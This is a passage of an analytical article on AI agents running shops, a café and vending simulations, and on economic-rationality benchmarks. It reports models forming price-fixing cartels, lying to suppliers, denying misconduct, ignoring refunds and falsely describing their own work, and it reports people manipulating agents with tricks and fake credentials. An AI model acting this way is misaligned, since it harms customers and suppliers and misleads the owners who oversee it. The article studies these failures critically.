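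Anthropic doesn't mention whether the profits account for model fees or the time of the people who helped. It concedes that the business still couldn't reliably make a profit even on its most popular items. With four machines, Anthropic could have run a cleaner experiment by showing the agent purchase costs for only two of them, switching the pairs after a month, and comparing the profits.

### Customers who set out to cheat

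Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try the setups from both phases in their newsroom to see how the agent would cope with less familiar customers. The agent was supposed to order stock, set prices and make a profit, but the reporters quickly manipulated it (Vending Times, *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco*, 2026). They talked it into giving away its entire inventory, and the business went bankrupt (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026).

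This result shows a serious weakness, but we can't use it to predict losses in an ordinary shop, where far fewer customers would try such tricks than in the newsroom. Suppose every item costs the shop 6 dollars and sells for 10. If one customer in a hundred gets an item for free, the shop makes 99 × 4 − 6 = 390 dollars on a hundred customers instead of 400. It would lose money only if more than 40 in a hundred got one for free.

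This calculation assumes that each cheat takes only one item. The happy-hour customer obtained nearly 50,000 dollars in credit by himself, which would wipe out the profit on thousands of honest sales. Limiting what an agent can give away in one transaction may therefore protect an owner better than having mostly honest customers. Andon Labs had such a safeguard when someone created a Slack profile identical to an employee's and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for 5 dollars each. Nobody got one, because a person had to approve every purchase. (The software had shown the agent only the user's name, so even a careful model would have had trouble spotting the fake.)

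A later agent resisted misuse better. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a trial in which about 25 of its editors and reporters tried to misuse Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to buy firearms and marijuana. It also rejected a request that one editor backed with a fake letter on hotel letterhead, which named senior *Fortune* staff and said the request was officially approved. Agents may have become harder to fool since the newsroom trial, but the two tests differ too much to show this, because Vendo had no stock to discount or give away.

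### Andon Market and its rent

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a store in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district and told an agent called Luna, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to spend less than 100,000 dollars and turn a profit. The founders signed a three-year lease and helped with permits. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna made nearly all the decisions about what to sell and how the store should look. Luna also hired two employees, and it runs the store through email, a phone line, security cameras and a company card. The founders said from the start that they didn't expect the business to be lucrative. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna, however, predicted a profit within three months.

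A checklist would have caught some of Luna's early mistakes. Luna forgot to schedule anyone for the opening weekend and had to find an employee at the last minute. Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices* reports that it also set up no window displays and bought too many toilet seat covers. It ordered too many kinds of scented candles as well. These mistakes probably cost only a small part of the budget.

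Slashdot quotes an SFGate reporter who visited about five months after the opening, when 60,000 of the 100,000 dollars was left. The rent is 7,500 dollars a month, or 37,500 over five months. If the rent came out of Luna's budget, it could account for 94 percent of the 40,000-dollar drop, and a store that paid the same rent but did no business would have ended up with about the same balance.

The budget probably didn't pay the rent, though. The SFGate reporter also wrote that revenue lagged far behind the cost of running the model, so the balance would have been falling even before any other expense. If the drop included the rent, only 2,500 dollars of it would be left to cover this shortfall, the opening stock, the contractors and five months of wages, which is far too little. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg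 report, put the loss at about 13,000 dollars by April. The reported balance therefore probably leaves out at least one large cost. If that cost is the rent, the rent explains none of the reported drop, and the store's real loss was closer to 77,500 dollars.

In May, Observer reported that Luna estimated the store's monthly costs at roughly 14,300 dollars and its revenue at 6,000 to 8,000, which is a loss of 6,300 to 8,300 dollars a month. Without the rent, the store would roughly break even, with a monthly result between a loss of 800 dollars and a profit of 1,200.

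But these estimates probably also leave out some costs. After rent, 6,800 dollars remains. Two full-time employees together work about 347 hours a month, so spending all of it on wages would pay them just under 20 dollars an hour, roughly the city's minimum wage. Nothing would be left to buy stock or pay for the model. If the 14,300 dollars covers only rent and wages, and the store pays half the selling price for its goods, it needs sales of 28,600 dollars a month, or about 950 dollars a day, to break even. Luna had calculated that the store needed about 500 dollars a day, and it was taking in 200 to 270.

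On these assumptions, the store would have lost money even with free rent, because monthly sales of 7,000 dollars would leave 3,500 after paying for the goods, about half of what the wages cost. Its main problem would then be too few customers, or at least too few who want what it sells. The SFGate reporter found nobody else there on a sunny weekday afternoon, despite the good location for foot traffic, and thought the stock was full of things nobody needed. When a reporter for *IEEE Spectrum* spoke to a clerk about an hour into his shift, two people had come in and left with free pins and stickers. The reporters' two visits are weak evidence, but they are consistent with Luna's own sales figures.

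The store's design may put off some of the customers it does get. A clerk can't ring up a soda, so the customer has to pick up a phone and order it from Luna. When the SFGate reporter tried this, Luna misheard "Olipop", a soda brand, as "lollipop". This arrangement suits an experiment in what an agent can do, but it's an odd choice for a store trying to make money.

*The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna came to dismiss an employee in August who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had forgotten it. It gave warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. Lukas Petersson, one of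 the founders, thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

This is a clearer case of forgetting than Claudius's discounts, because the policy was still in Luna's records and Luna applied it once someone told it to look. A larger memory alone wouldn't fix that. The agent also needs a prompt to check its notes at the right moment, such as a reminder or a fixed procedure.

### Andon Café's purchases and sales

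Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month and put an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini, in charge of it. Mona handled the registrations, hired two baristas, managed them over Slack and ordered the supplies. During the first week of stocking up, it bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. Willison (2026) notes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that when fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, Mona ordered 22.5 kilos of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves, on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

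Mona's scheduling mistakes may have cost more than these orders, which were probably cheap. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times in the first two weeks and had to place expensive emergency orders with a grocery delivery service. It also placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which wasted 106 dollars in delivery fees.

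The café had sales of 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in its first 14 days. Mona showed some talent for making deals. One customer paid $952 in advance for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the sales figure includes both payments, they make up more than a quarter of it. Both deals probably depended on the publicity around the café, so an ordinary coffee shop couldn't count on similar ones.

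Comparing purchases with sales is a fairer way to judge Mona than looking at the bank balance, because Mona chose what to buy but not what the premises cost. The published figures allow only a rough comparison. According to an Associated Press report carried in Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, the café had made more than $5,700 in sales by May and had less than $5,000 left from a budget of about $21,000. If the sales went into the same account, the café had spent about $21,000 + $5,700 − $5,000 = $21,700.

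Much of this went on one-time setup costs. PYMNTS mentions a 13,000-dollar deposit among the urgent items on Mona's first task list. If the deposit came out of the budget, other spending was about 8,700 dollars, which is 3,000 more than the 5,700 in sales, and some of it bought equipment and stock that the café still had. If the deposit was paid from elsewhere, the gap was 16,000 dollars. Mona could therefore be responsible for a shortfall of anywhere from 3,000 dollars or less to most of the missing money, depending on who paid the deposit and how much of the other spending was for setup. A refundable deposit lowers the bank balance but isn't a loss.

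By June, Andon Labs had switched Mona to GPT-5.5. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that during a visit, a screen in the café showed 18,486 kronor left of 300,000, a loss of 94 percent since March 15. That period includes a month of preparation before the café opened.

The starting amounts also don't match. One is 300,000 kronor, about 32,000 dollars at the exchange rate PYMNTS used, which is roughly 100,000 kronor more than the budget in the Associated Press report. Andon Labs may have added money in between, or the two reports may have counted the budget differently. If the company added 100,000 kronor, the café could have lost nearly 130,000 between the two reports; otherwise, it lost less than 30,000.

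A barista told Nextgov that the earlier model had been relaxed, while GPT-5.5 checked how much of everything was in stock and asked whether the staff had tried to sell a table some cinnamon buns. On the day of the visit, the café had no cinnamon buns because Mona hadn't ordered any, and most of the menu was unavailable. Mona had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and arranged a 5 a.m. Sunday delivery although the driver had no way to get in.

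The second model took over a café that had already spent most of its money, and an agent with 18,000 kronor can't fill its shelves as freely as one with 300,000. The novelty may also have worn off by then. So we can't conclude that one model tends to buy too much and the other too little, like the different agents in STOCKTAKE. To compare the models, Andon Labs would have to alternate them, for example every two weeks, and give each the same starting cash and stock.

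### How much did the agents run?

People did much of the work in all of these businesses, including some of the management. They approved purchases, canceled ruinous promotions, dealt with the landlord and told Luna to reread its rules. A clerk at Andon Market told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and an AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. He also called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

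Luna gives a different account in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's own voice. It describes making dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. But an agent's description of its own work is poor evidence. In one of the office deployments, a GPT-5 agent told Andon Labs that it used a script to fill an Amazon shopping cart, and gave the script's name and inputs, but no such script existed. Andon Labs' logs could show how many of Luna's decisions people prompted or corrected. That count wouldn't be enough to judge how much people influenced the business, because one canceled promotion can matter more than many routine orders.

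Human help probably makes the financial results better than the agents' decisions alone would have. Publicity brings in customers who want to trick the agent, especially in the offices of AI companies, where Andon Labs reports several attempts a day on each machine. But it also brings in people who buy a coffee mainly because an AI runs the café.

The operators also benefit from the attention. Andon Labs earns most of its money by testing models for AI developers before release, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. In September 2026 the company announced Pion, an agent meant to run any company autonomously. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market beyond marketing the startup. That seems too harsh, since the company has published failures that would embarrass most sellers of business software.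 Its interests still affect what the public learns. A monthly statement of rent, wages, stock and model fees would be far more useful for judging the agents than an anecdote about a funny order of eggs, but it makes a less appealing story.

Each deployment is also a single case with no control group. Small shops and cafés often lose money in their first months under human managers too, and nobody ran a similar store under a human manager for comparison. AutoVend had a formula for comparison, but none of these businesses did. Adding one would be easiest for vending machines. Andon Labs could randomly assign each week's orders and prices to either the agent or a formula, while the same people restocked the machines. If the agent beat the formula by 50 dollars a week on average, and weekly profits typically varied by 100 dollars, the difference would be roughly one and a half times its standard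 error after about 16 weeks under each method, and twice its standard error after about 32.

### Trading contests and luck

Financial trading avoids some of these problems because a trading agent doesn't need a landlord or barista, and several models can trade in the same market at the same time. In 2025, the company Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, a contest in which language models traded with real money. However, a ranking from one such contest is weak evidence of skill unless the differences in results are much larger than chance would produce.

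If six models with no skill traded independently for two weeks, and luck typically moved each account up or down by 20 percent, the best would on average gain about 25 percent and the worst would lose about 25 percent. An observer who saw only the final ranking could easily mistake this luck for a difference in skill. The models may also make similar bets, in which case most of them gain when the market rises and the ranking mainly reflects who borrowed the most to invest.

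If a model could earn an extra 2 percent every two weeks, which would be an extraordinary return, luck of this size would still hide it in any single contest. The average gain would reach twice its standard error only after about 400 contests, or 15 years of continuous trading. The tungsten cubes are easier to interpret because Claudius sold them for less than it had paid, which loses money even without bad luck.

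## Stated payoffs in experiments, unstated goals in business

Claudius, the agent that ran Anthropic's office shop on Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 2025, gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. Gifts like these lose money, but they are mistakes only if the agent was trying to make money. If it also cared about pleasing people, it may have preferred to give the items away. A gambling experiment avoids this ambiguity because the experimenter states the payoffs and lets the chooser decide how much risk to take, so no preference about risk counts as a mistake. In a shop, the agent should follow the owner's preferences, which she has usually described in a sentence or two.

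### What the owners asked for

| Setting | Goal given to the model | Payoffs stated? | Left open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buchanan and Foster's portfolios | Choose the portfolio you prefer | Yes, as average return and risk | How much risk to take |
| STOCKTAKE's importer | Minimize total cost | Yes, including $20 per missed sale | Very little |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Maximize the bank balance after one year | No | Which methods are acceptable |
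| Anthropic's office shop | Generate profits and avoid bankruptcy | No | Acceptable methods, and the time horizon |
| Andon Market | Spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit | No | Acceptable methods, the time horizon and the treatment of staff |

Profit was a stated goal in all three shops, real and simulated, but the owners didn't say how much of it the agent should give up to keep a customer happy, treat an employee well or tell a supplier the truth. STOCKTAKE's importer had such a figure for customers, which shop owners seldom know, so the agent could weigh a missed sale directly against the price of air freight.

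The excerpt of Claudius's system prompt that Anthropic published gives the goal, the size of the shelves and the hourly fee for physical labor, but no rule about discounts, refunds or gifts. In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs tells the agent that only its bank balance after a year counts. This instruction specifies the time horizon, but taken literally, it also means that honesty and obeying the law don't count.

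The time horizon alone can change which choice is more profitable. Suppose a customer wants 3 dollars back for a stale drink and will stop buying if the agent refuses. He brings in 1 dollar of profit a week, so the refund is worth paying if he keeps coming for more than three weeks. An agent with 15 days left in its simulated year makes more money by refusing. Claudius had no end date in the published excerpt, so with the same goal of making a profit, it would have done better to pay.

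Goodwill can in principle be converted into later sales in this way. Honesty and obeying the law are harder to convert, because an owner may care about them even when nobody would find out about a violation.

### Delegating with an incomplete instruction

Economists call this a principal-agent problem, because the two sides may differ in what they want and what they know. Owners of ordinary firms tie a manager's pay to profits and check the books. They can't write a contract that covers every situation, so they also rely on the manager to fill the gaps using custom, the law and a sense of what the owner would want.

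Buchanan and Foster point out that someone who delegates to a language model can't specify her preferences in advance for every decision. When she hasn't specified a preference, the model uses a default, such as the risk aversion Buchanan and Foster measured. Fine-tuning can change that default for one kind of question, but an owner first has to notice that the default matters.

Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) studied how people's instructions affect the results. In *Agentic Interactions*, participants wrote instructions for agents that negotiated for them as buyers or sellers in an experimental marketplace. The researchers compared the outcomes with those of people who negotiated with each other in the same setting. Outcomes varied at least as much between agents as between people, even though the same software had replaced many different bargainers.

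The researchers also matched each agent with different counterparties, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the instructions from the luck of the match. If Ann's agent pays 5 dollars less than Ben's on average when both face the same sellers, the difference probably comes from what Ann and Ben wrote. In the experiment, who designed an agent mattered as much as the information or code that agents shared, and often more.

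Imas and colleagues use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an agent to pursue one's own goal. They found that participants differed greatly in this ability and that their individual characteristics predicted the differences. They also warn of a "specification hazard", in which the problem can start with the instruction itself. The name is apparently modeled on moral hazard, the economists' term for when an agent takes advantage of not being watched.

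Some of the variation is what an agent that served its users faithfully would produce, since a seller who wants a quick sale should get a different result from one who wants the highest price. But differences in fluency imply that two owners with the same goal could earn different profits from the same model. Some of an agent's poor performance may therefore be due to whoever wrote its instructions. Anthropic partly accepts this for its own shop, and thinks many of Claudius's mistakes came from a lack of careful prompts and easy-to-use business tools.

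A shop produces hundreds of decisions that nobody foresaw, so its owner's instructions leave the agent more gaps to fill than they would in a single negotiation. But an owner who reads her agent's messages can step in and correct a bad instruction on the second day. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) criticizes studies of this kind for leaving aside how much control users keep while the agent works.

More detailed instructions help only if the owner is right about what works. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a contest in which people from around the world wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents, which then held over 180,000 negotiations with each other. Cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse, though Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that many participants had assumed a ruthless agent would do best. An owner who told her agent to be tough could therefore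 have lost money. But both sides were language models, and warmth may have helped partly because models readily try to please a friendly counterpart, which a human wholesaler may not do.

Another approach is to ask the principal more questions. For Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed 69 employees, each with a budget of 100 dollars, about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Their answers became their agents' system prompts, and the employees later exchanged the actual goods. Such an interview can establish how much money each item is worth to the participants because they know what they own. A shop owner would have to decide how much weight to give situations that haven't come up yet, such as an employee who keeps arriving late.

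### A consistent shopkeeper that loses money

If an agent isn't told how much profit to give up to please a customer and decides for itself, it can be rational in the economist's sense and still ruin the shop. Suppose the shop pays 10 dollars for an item. The store next door sells it for 10 dollars too, so nobody will pay more. Customers are pleased if they get it for 7 dollars or less, and the agent values a pleased customer at 4 dollars. A sale at 10 dollars makes no profit and pleases nobody, so the agent values it at 0. A sale at 7 dollars loses 3 dollars but pleases a customer, so the agent values it at 4 − 3 = 1 dollar. The agent therefore charges 7 dollars, even though the shop loses money on every sale.

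A researcher could give this agent a budget test by handing it 60 dollars a day to keep or spend on discounts, and varying the size of discount needed to please someone.

| Day | Discount needed per customer | Dollars kept | Customers pleased | Cost of the other day's bundle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $3 | 0 | 20 | $60 |
| 2 | $5 | 60 | 0 | $100 |

On the first day, the agent could have kept the 60 dollars but preferred to please 20 customers. On the second day, pleasing 20 customers would have cost 100 dollars, more than it had, so keeping the money doesn't contradict its earlier choice. Because the agent always maximizes dollars kept plus four times the number of pleased customers, it will satisfy GARP with a CCEI of 1 over any number of days, even though it spends the owner's 60 dollars on every day like the first.

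The agent might be right to give the discount. If a pleased customer comes back and brings in more than 3 dollars of extra profit, a manager who insisted on 10 dollars would do worse. GARP can't distinguish discounts that pay off this way from those that don't, because it doesn't account for what customers do next.

### Telling a taste from a mistake

A stable trade-off is one sign of a genuine preference. An agent that valued a pleased customer at 4 dollars would grant discounts of up to 4 dollars and refuse larger ones, regardless of the product or how the customer phrased the request. Claudius's gifts don't look like this. It gave away both a bag of chips and a tungsten cube, and their very different costs imply very different values for a pleased customer. Its reversal on discount codes doesn't suggest a stable trade-off either.

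Some of Claudius's decisions served neither profit nor goodwill. Accepting the 100-dollar offer for Irn-Bru would have earned the shop up to 85 dollars and pleased the customer, so no positive weights on the two goals can justify passing up the offer. For a time, Claudius told customers to send their payments to an account it had invented, which can't have pleased them and didn't help the shop.

If an agent sells below cost because it never looked up the cost, its losses should stop once the software shows it the purchase price, whereas they should continue if the cause is an inclination to please people. The second phase of Anthropic's shop doesn't show which explanation is right, because many other things changed when Claudius gained access to its purchase costs.

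The owner could also spell out the goal by telling the agent that she values a customer's satisfaction only for what he later spends. If the discounts then stop, the problem was probably the original instruction. Models respond to such clarifications. In the mock store, for example, they became much more sensitive to price when told to prioritize it.

But an agent that had lost track of its goal would also improve. That may be why reminders of the profit goal often helped in the office shops, even though the goal was already in the system prompt. To separate the two explanations, half of the agents could receive the original sentence again halfway through a run, and the other half a new sentence with the exchange rate. Discounts should fall equally in both groups if the agents only needed a reminder, and much further in the second group if they lacked the exchange rate.

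### Price fixing in Vending-Bench Arena

Claudius was too generous for a business with a profit goal. In 2026, agents with a profit goal made the opposite mistake in Vending-Bench Arena. In this competitive version of Vending-Bench 2, each agent runs its own machine at the same location. The agents can email and trade with each other, but Andon Labs scores them individually. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), their mission was to make more money than the other models. If the agents understood it that way, a dollar lost by the leading rival was worth as much to them as a dollar they earned.

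Early that year, Claude Opus 4.6 organized a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to 3 dollars. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the model also deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later in simulated time.

In July, Claude Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The agents knew their rivals were AI systems but not which models. According to the Russian business site Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the first price agreement, under which nobody would sell water for less than 2.15 dollars a bottle. The wholesale price was 1.50 dollars. Once the others had agreed, GPT-5.6 Sol cut its own price to 2.14 dollars. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched the new price the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had broken the agreement first, then complained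 to the simulation's management and asked for a penalty.

A profit maximizer might break a price agreement, depending on how it expects its rivals to react. Suppose three machines sell 90 bottles a day between them, each bottle costs 1.50 dollars, and customers always choose the lowest price. At 2.15 dollars, each machine sells 30 bottles and makes 30 × 0.65 = 19.50 dollars a day. An agent that undercuts the others by a cent sells all 90 and makes 90 × 0.64 = 57.60, a gain of 38.10 dollars on the first day. If the others then match its price, each machine makes 19.20 a day, so the agent loses only 30 cents a day and stays ahead for about four months. If the price war continues down to 1.50, however, nobody makes a profit, and the agent loses its first-day gain in two days.

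TechRepublic reports that Andon Labs counted 11 broken truces for Claude Opus 5, two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. These counts don't adjust for the number of agreements each model made, and a model that makes more agreements has more of them to break. In a later post, Andon Labs adds that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six games. Claude Opus 5 also sold goods wholesale to its rivals, offered discounts only to those that kept the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war against those that refused.

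Claude Opus 5's much-quoted result of $11,182 comes from the solo version of the test, although TechRepublic attributes it to the competitive version, the Arena. According to the Japanese news site TechFeed, Claude Opus 5 finished the Arena with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol (about $7,400) and ahead of Kimi K3 (about $3,200).

Claude Opus 5 saved very little by paying almost no refunds. Over the six games, it paid 8.54 dollars in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid 655 dollars and still won. The difference is about 108 dollars a game, or 1.5 percent of Claude Opus 5's final balance. In one game, Claude Opus 5's reasoning was that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens and carried no clear penalty.

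Lying to suppliers can be more profitable than telling the truth. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose. By this standard, Claude Opus 5.5 lied in a solo game in September when it told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 a can for sodas. It was paying $1.35, and its existing supplier had refused to drop the price to $1.00. The new supplier matched the false price, which saved 35 cents a can.

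Across models, though, dishonesty and profit are not closely linked. GPT-6 Astra has the highest solo score, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied. GPT-6 Sol, in second place, lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't been charged for. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by Claude Opus 4.8, which formed fewer cartels than its predecessors but also made less money. GPT-6 Astra's result suggests that a model skilled enough at purchasing and pricing can do without lies, although the comparison between Opus 4.8 and its predecessors alone would suggest that honesty reduces profit.

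### What a model "really" wants

Claudius and Claude Opus 5 had different customers, tools and competitors, so their behavior could differ even if their aims were the same. We therefore can't conclude from their behavior that Claudius cared about people and Claude Opus 5 cares only about money. To infer their preferences from their choices, we also need to know what options each believed it had.

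Andon Labs acknowledges that the Arena's agents knew they were in a simulation. An agent that believes its suppliers are software may think that lying to them harms nobody, much as a poker player can bluff without being a dishonest person. Lukas Petersson, one of the company's founders, replies that people usually understand the difference between a game and real life, but that nobody has shown that current models do. His reply is a good reason to treat the results as a serious warning, but they still don't measure how models would treat real suppliers.

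The simulation also did nothing to discourage misconduct. An agent that reported a rival to management always got an automatic reply that its report "may or may not be acted upon", and nobody ever intervened. At one point Claude Opus 5 recognized that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but it later made similar proposals. Knowing the law wasn't enough to stop it under these conditions, though we can't tell whether it gave the law no weight or just less weight than winning a game without penalties.

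Claudius's gifts are just as ambiguous. They may come from a habit of helpfulness, as Anthropic suspects. A model with this habit may treat "Can I have a discount?" as an instruction to carry out, without caring whether the customer is happy. It would make many of the same choices as an agent that did care, and someone reading its sales records couldn't tell the two apart.

Different Claude models also behaved differently. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, although it still lied to suppliers. It faced different rivals than Claude Opus 5 had, and those rivals didn't collude either, so the improvement may not be due to the model alone. Its repeated refusals do suggest a general rule against collusion,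 but it evidently had no such rule against inventing quotes. A principal therefore can't assume that an agent that behaves well in one area will behave well in another.

A revealed preference test could replace some of this guesswork. Andon Labs could tell the agents that it will fine them for each lie it finds, and vary the fine between runs, for example from 0 to 200 dollars. An agent that treats honesty only as a cost would lie whenever it expected to gain more than the fine, while an agent that wouldn't lie for any amount of money would be honest even with no fine. Most models would probably fall in between, and the fine at which they stopped lying would give an exchange rate between money and honesty, at least for behavior inside a simulation.

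Owners who don't want to wait for such results can state their limits. TechRepublic cites a separate study, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behavior in every model tested. The result is encouraging for rules an owner can think of in advance, such as a ban on price fixing or false quotes. It doesn't help with the cases she fails to foresee, which are the reason her instructions were incomplete.

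### Losses that serve no goal

Unstated goals can't explain everything that went wrong. Mona ordered eggs for a café without a stove, and Luna failed to schedule anyone for Andon Market's opening weekend. Neither action served a plausible goal. Even an owner who wanted happy customers, contented staff or a famous shop rather than profit would have wanted employees there that weekend.

One can imagine a goal for any action, so a supposed goal explains something only if it also predicts other choices. A taste for eggs could explain why Mona had eggs, but it wouldn't predict the napkins, the rubber gloves or the late orders. Poor planning predicts all of them. Mona also took a loss on an event in return for what Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* describes as strategic exposure, and this is harder to interpret. It could have been a sensible advertising expense, a weakness for publicity or an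 excuse for a bad deal, and only the café's later sales could help to decide which.

The strongest evidence that unstated goals are not a general explanation for models' poor business results comes from simulations that leave little room for such goals. In AutoVend, the Shanghai vending simulation, customers don't send messages and there is no staff to treat kindly, yet four of the five models earned less than a simple formula did. In STOCKTAKE, which left even less room for unstated goals, two of the four models also did worse on average than a simple rule.

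## Larger models and reasoning training: do the gains reach business tasks?

Most models did poorly in AutoVend. Larger models with longer reasoning training might do better, but only if the improvements that help a model answer economics questions also help it run a business. There is good evidence that models have become better at answering these questions, but much less evidence that this helps them in business.

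### STEER's 64 elements of rationality

Budget and gambling experiments each test only a few principles. Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024), in *STEER*, set out to cover the whole field and divided economic rationality into 64 "elements", each with a defined right answer. The elements fall into four groups:

- Foundations, such as arithmetic, probability, logic and working out what someone else believes.
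- Decisions made alone, such as maximizing expected value and ignoring money already spent.
- Decisions that depend on other people's choices, which game theory covers.
- Decisions on behalf of others, such as counting votes or choosing an auction format.

The harder elements build on the simpler ones. For example, to rule out moves that are never worth making in a game, a model has to read a table of payoffs and find the best reply to a given move. If it fails the harder task, its scores on the simpler ones can show where it went wrong.

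All questions are multiple choice and have a grade level for difficulty. Where economic theory leaves the answer open, Raman and colleagues counted the risk-neutral answer as correct. A risk-averse chooser would therefore lose marks even if its choices were consistent, as it would on Ge and colleagues' gambles.

The 14 models tested were all from 2023 or earlier. GPT-4 Turbo answered 63.6 percent of the questions correctly, GPT-3.5 Turbo 61.7, Llama 2 70B 41.7 and Llama 2 7B 9.1. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters did not reliably beat random guessing. GPT-4 Turbo did well on easy questions but was no better than chance from grade 9 up. Grade 9 questions include finding the best reply to a rival's move. For example, if a rival charges 3 dollars, and a shop would earn 90 dollars by charging 2 and 120 by charging 3, the best reply is to charge 3.

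Scores rose with model size, but part of this gain may have little to do with economics. Random guessing among four options gets 25 percent right on average, so a score of 9.1 percent is too low to result from ignorance alone. The smallest models probably often failed to answer with one of the listed letters.

Changing the prompt also raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on avoiding the certainty effect, with no change to the model's size or training. The score rose from 0.08 to 0.51, on a scale where 0 means guessing, when the model had to explain its reasoning.

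### STEER-ME and the first reasoning model

A year later, *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025) added 58 elements on consumer choice, production, and supply and demand, and tested 27 models. The largest model was no longer reliably the best, and most large models failed badly on at least a few elements.

The exception was o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in 2024. It was the most accurate model on all 13 elements it was tested on, including profit maximization, where the others scored close to chance. Because of the cost, the researchers tested it on only those 13, compared with 35 for the other commercial models, so its lead might have been smaller on the rest.

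One of the profit questions shows what such a score measures. A wallet maker has capital of 3.3 and must decide how much to add for the next day. With capital K he produces 3.97 × K^0.45 wallets, which sell for 2.74 each on average. He values the next day's revenue at 37 percent of its amount, and adding x units of capital costs x². He should therefore maximize

0.37 × 2.74 × 3.97 × (3.3 + x)^0.45 − x².

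The options for x are 0.44, 0.14, 1.1 and 0.09. Putting them into the formula gives 7.10, 7.01, 6.64 and 6.97, so the answer is 0.44. A model can find it this way without knowing how to derive the best value. Every correct answer from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Raman and colleagues spot-checked on this element used the shortcut. When GPT-4o had to reason before it saw the options, its accuracy fell from 33.2 to 27.1 percent, barely above guessing. When there were no options at all, none of the models tested got more than 10 percent right. (This part did not include o1-preview.)

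A shop owner can't give her agent four prices and promise that one is the best. But trying out values is a good method for an agent that can run code, since a short program could test a thousand values of x in a second. The harder part in a real shop is estimating how sales depend on price. The test is therefore too strict about calculation and doesn't measure estimation.

Larger models also made mistakes that were harder to spot. One element asks for the cheapest way to reach a given level of satisfaction. In 51 percent of its wrong answers, GPT-4o instead solved the more familiar problem of getting the most satisfaction from a fixed budget, compared with 23 percent for the smaller GPT-4o mini.

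Some evidence suggests that basic skills carry over to closely related questions. Many utility and production functions contain exponents, like the 0.45 in the wallet question. Models that were relatively good at exponents lost less accuracy when a problem included them, with a correlation of 0.77. This is very narrow transfer, though, from one multiple-choice question to another that includes the same calculation.

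### Training on economics problems

In *Reasoning Like an Economist*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on such problems. They first compared six existing models on questions drawn mostly from STEER. The table shows the share of correct answers for three of these models.

| Model | Mathematics | Decisions alone | Games | Reasoning about others | Logic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
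| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 90% | 75% | 63% | 74% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88% | 78% | 51% | 68% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 84% | 63% | 78% | 64% |

A small reasoning model matched GPT-4o on games and mathematics but scored far lower on logic. It also did slightly worse on individual decisions than a conversational model of the same size. So reasoning training raised only some scores, at least in these models, which are now several generations old.

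Zhou and colleagues trained the small reasoning model further and called the result Recon. They collected 1,800 training problems and 300 test problems from the 15 categories that were hardest for models, such as repeated games and the certainty effect. They had a stronger model, QwQ-32B, answer the training problems, then trained the small model to imitate the 868 correct solutions.

Recon then practiced by reinforcement learning. It answered each problem several times, and the training compared each answer's reward with the group's average:

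advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards.

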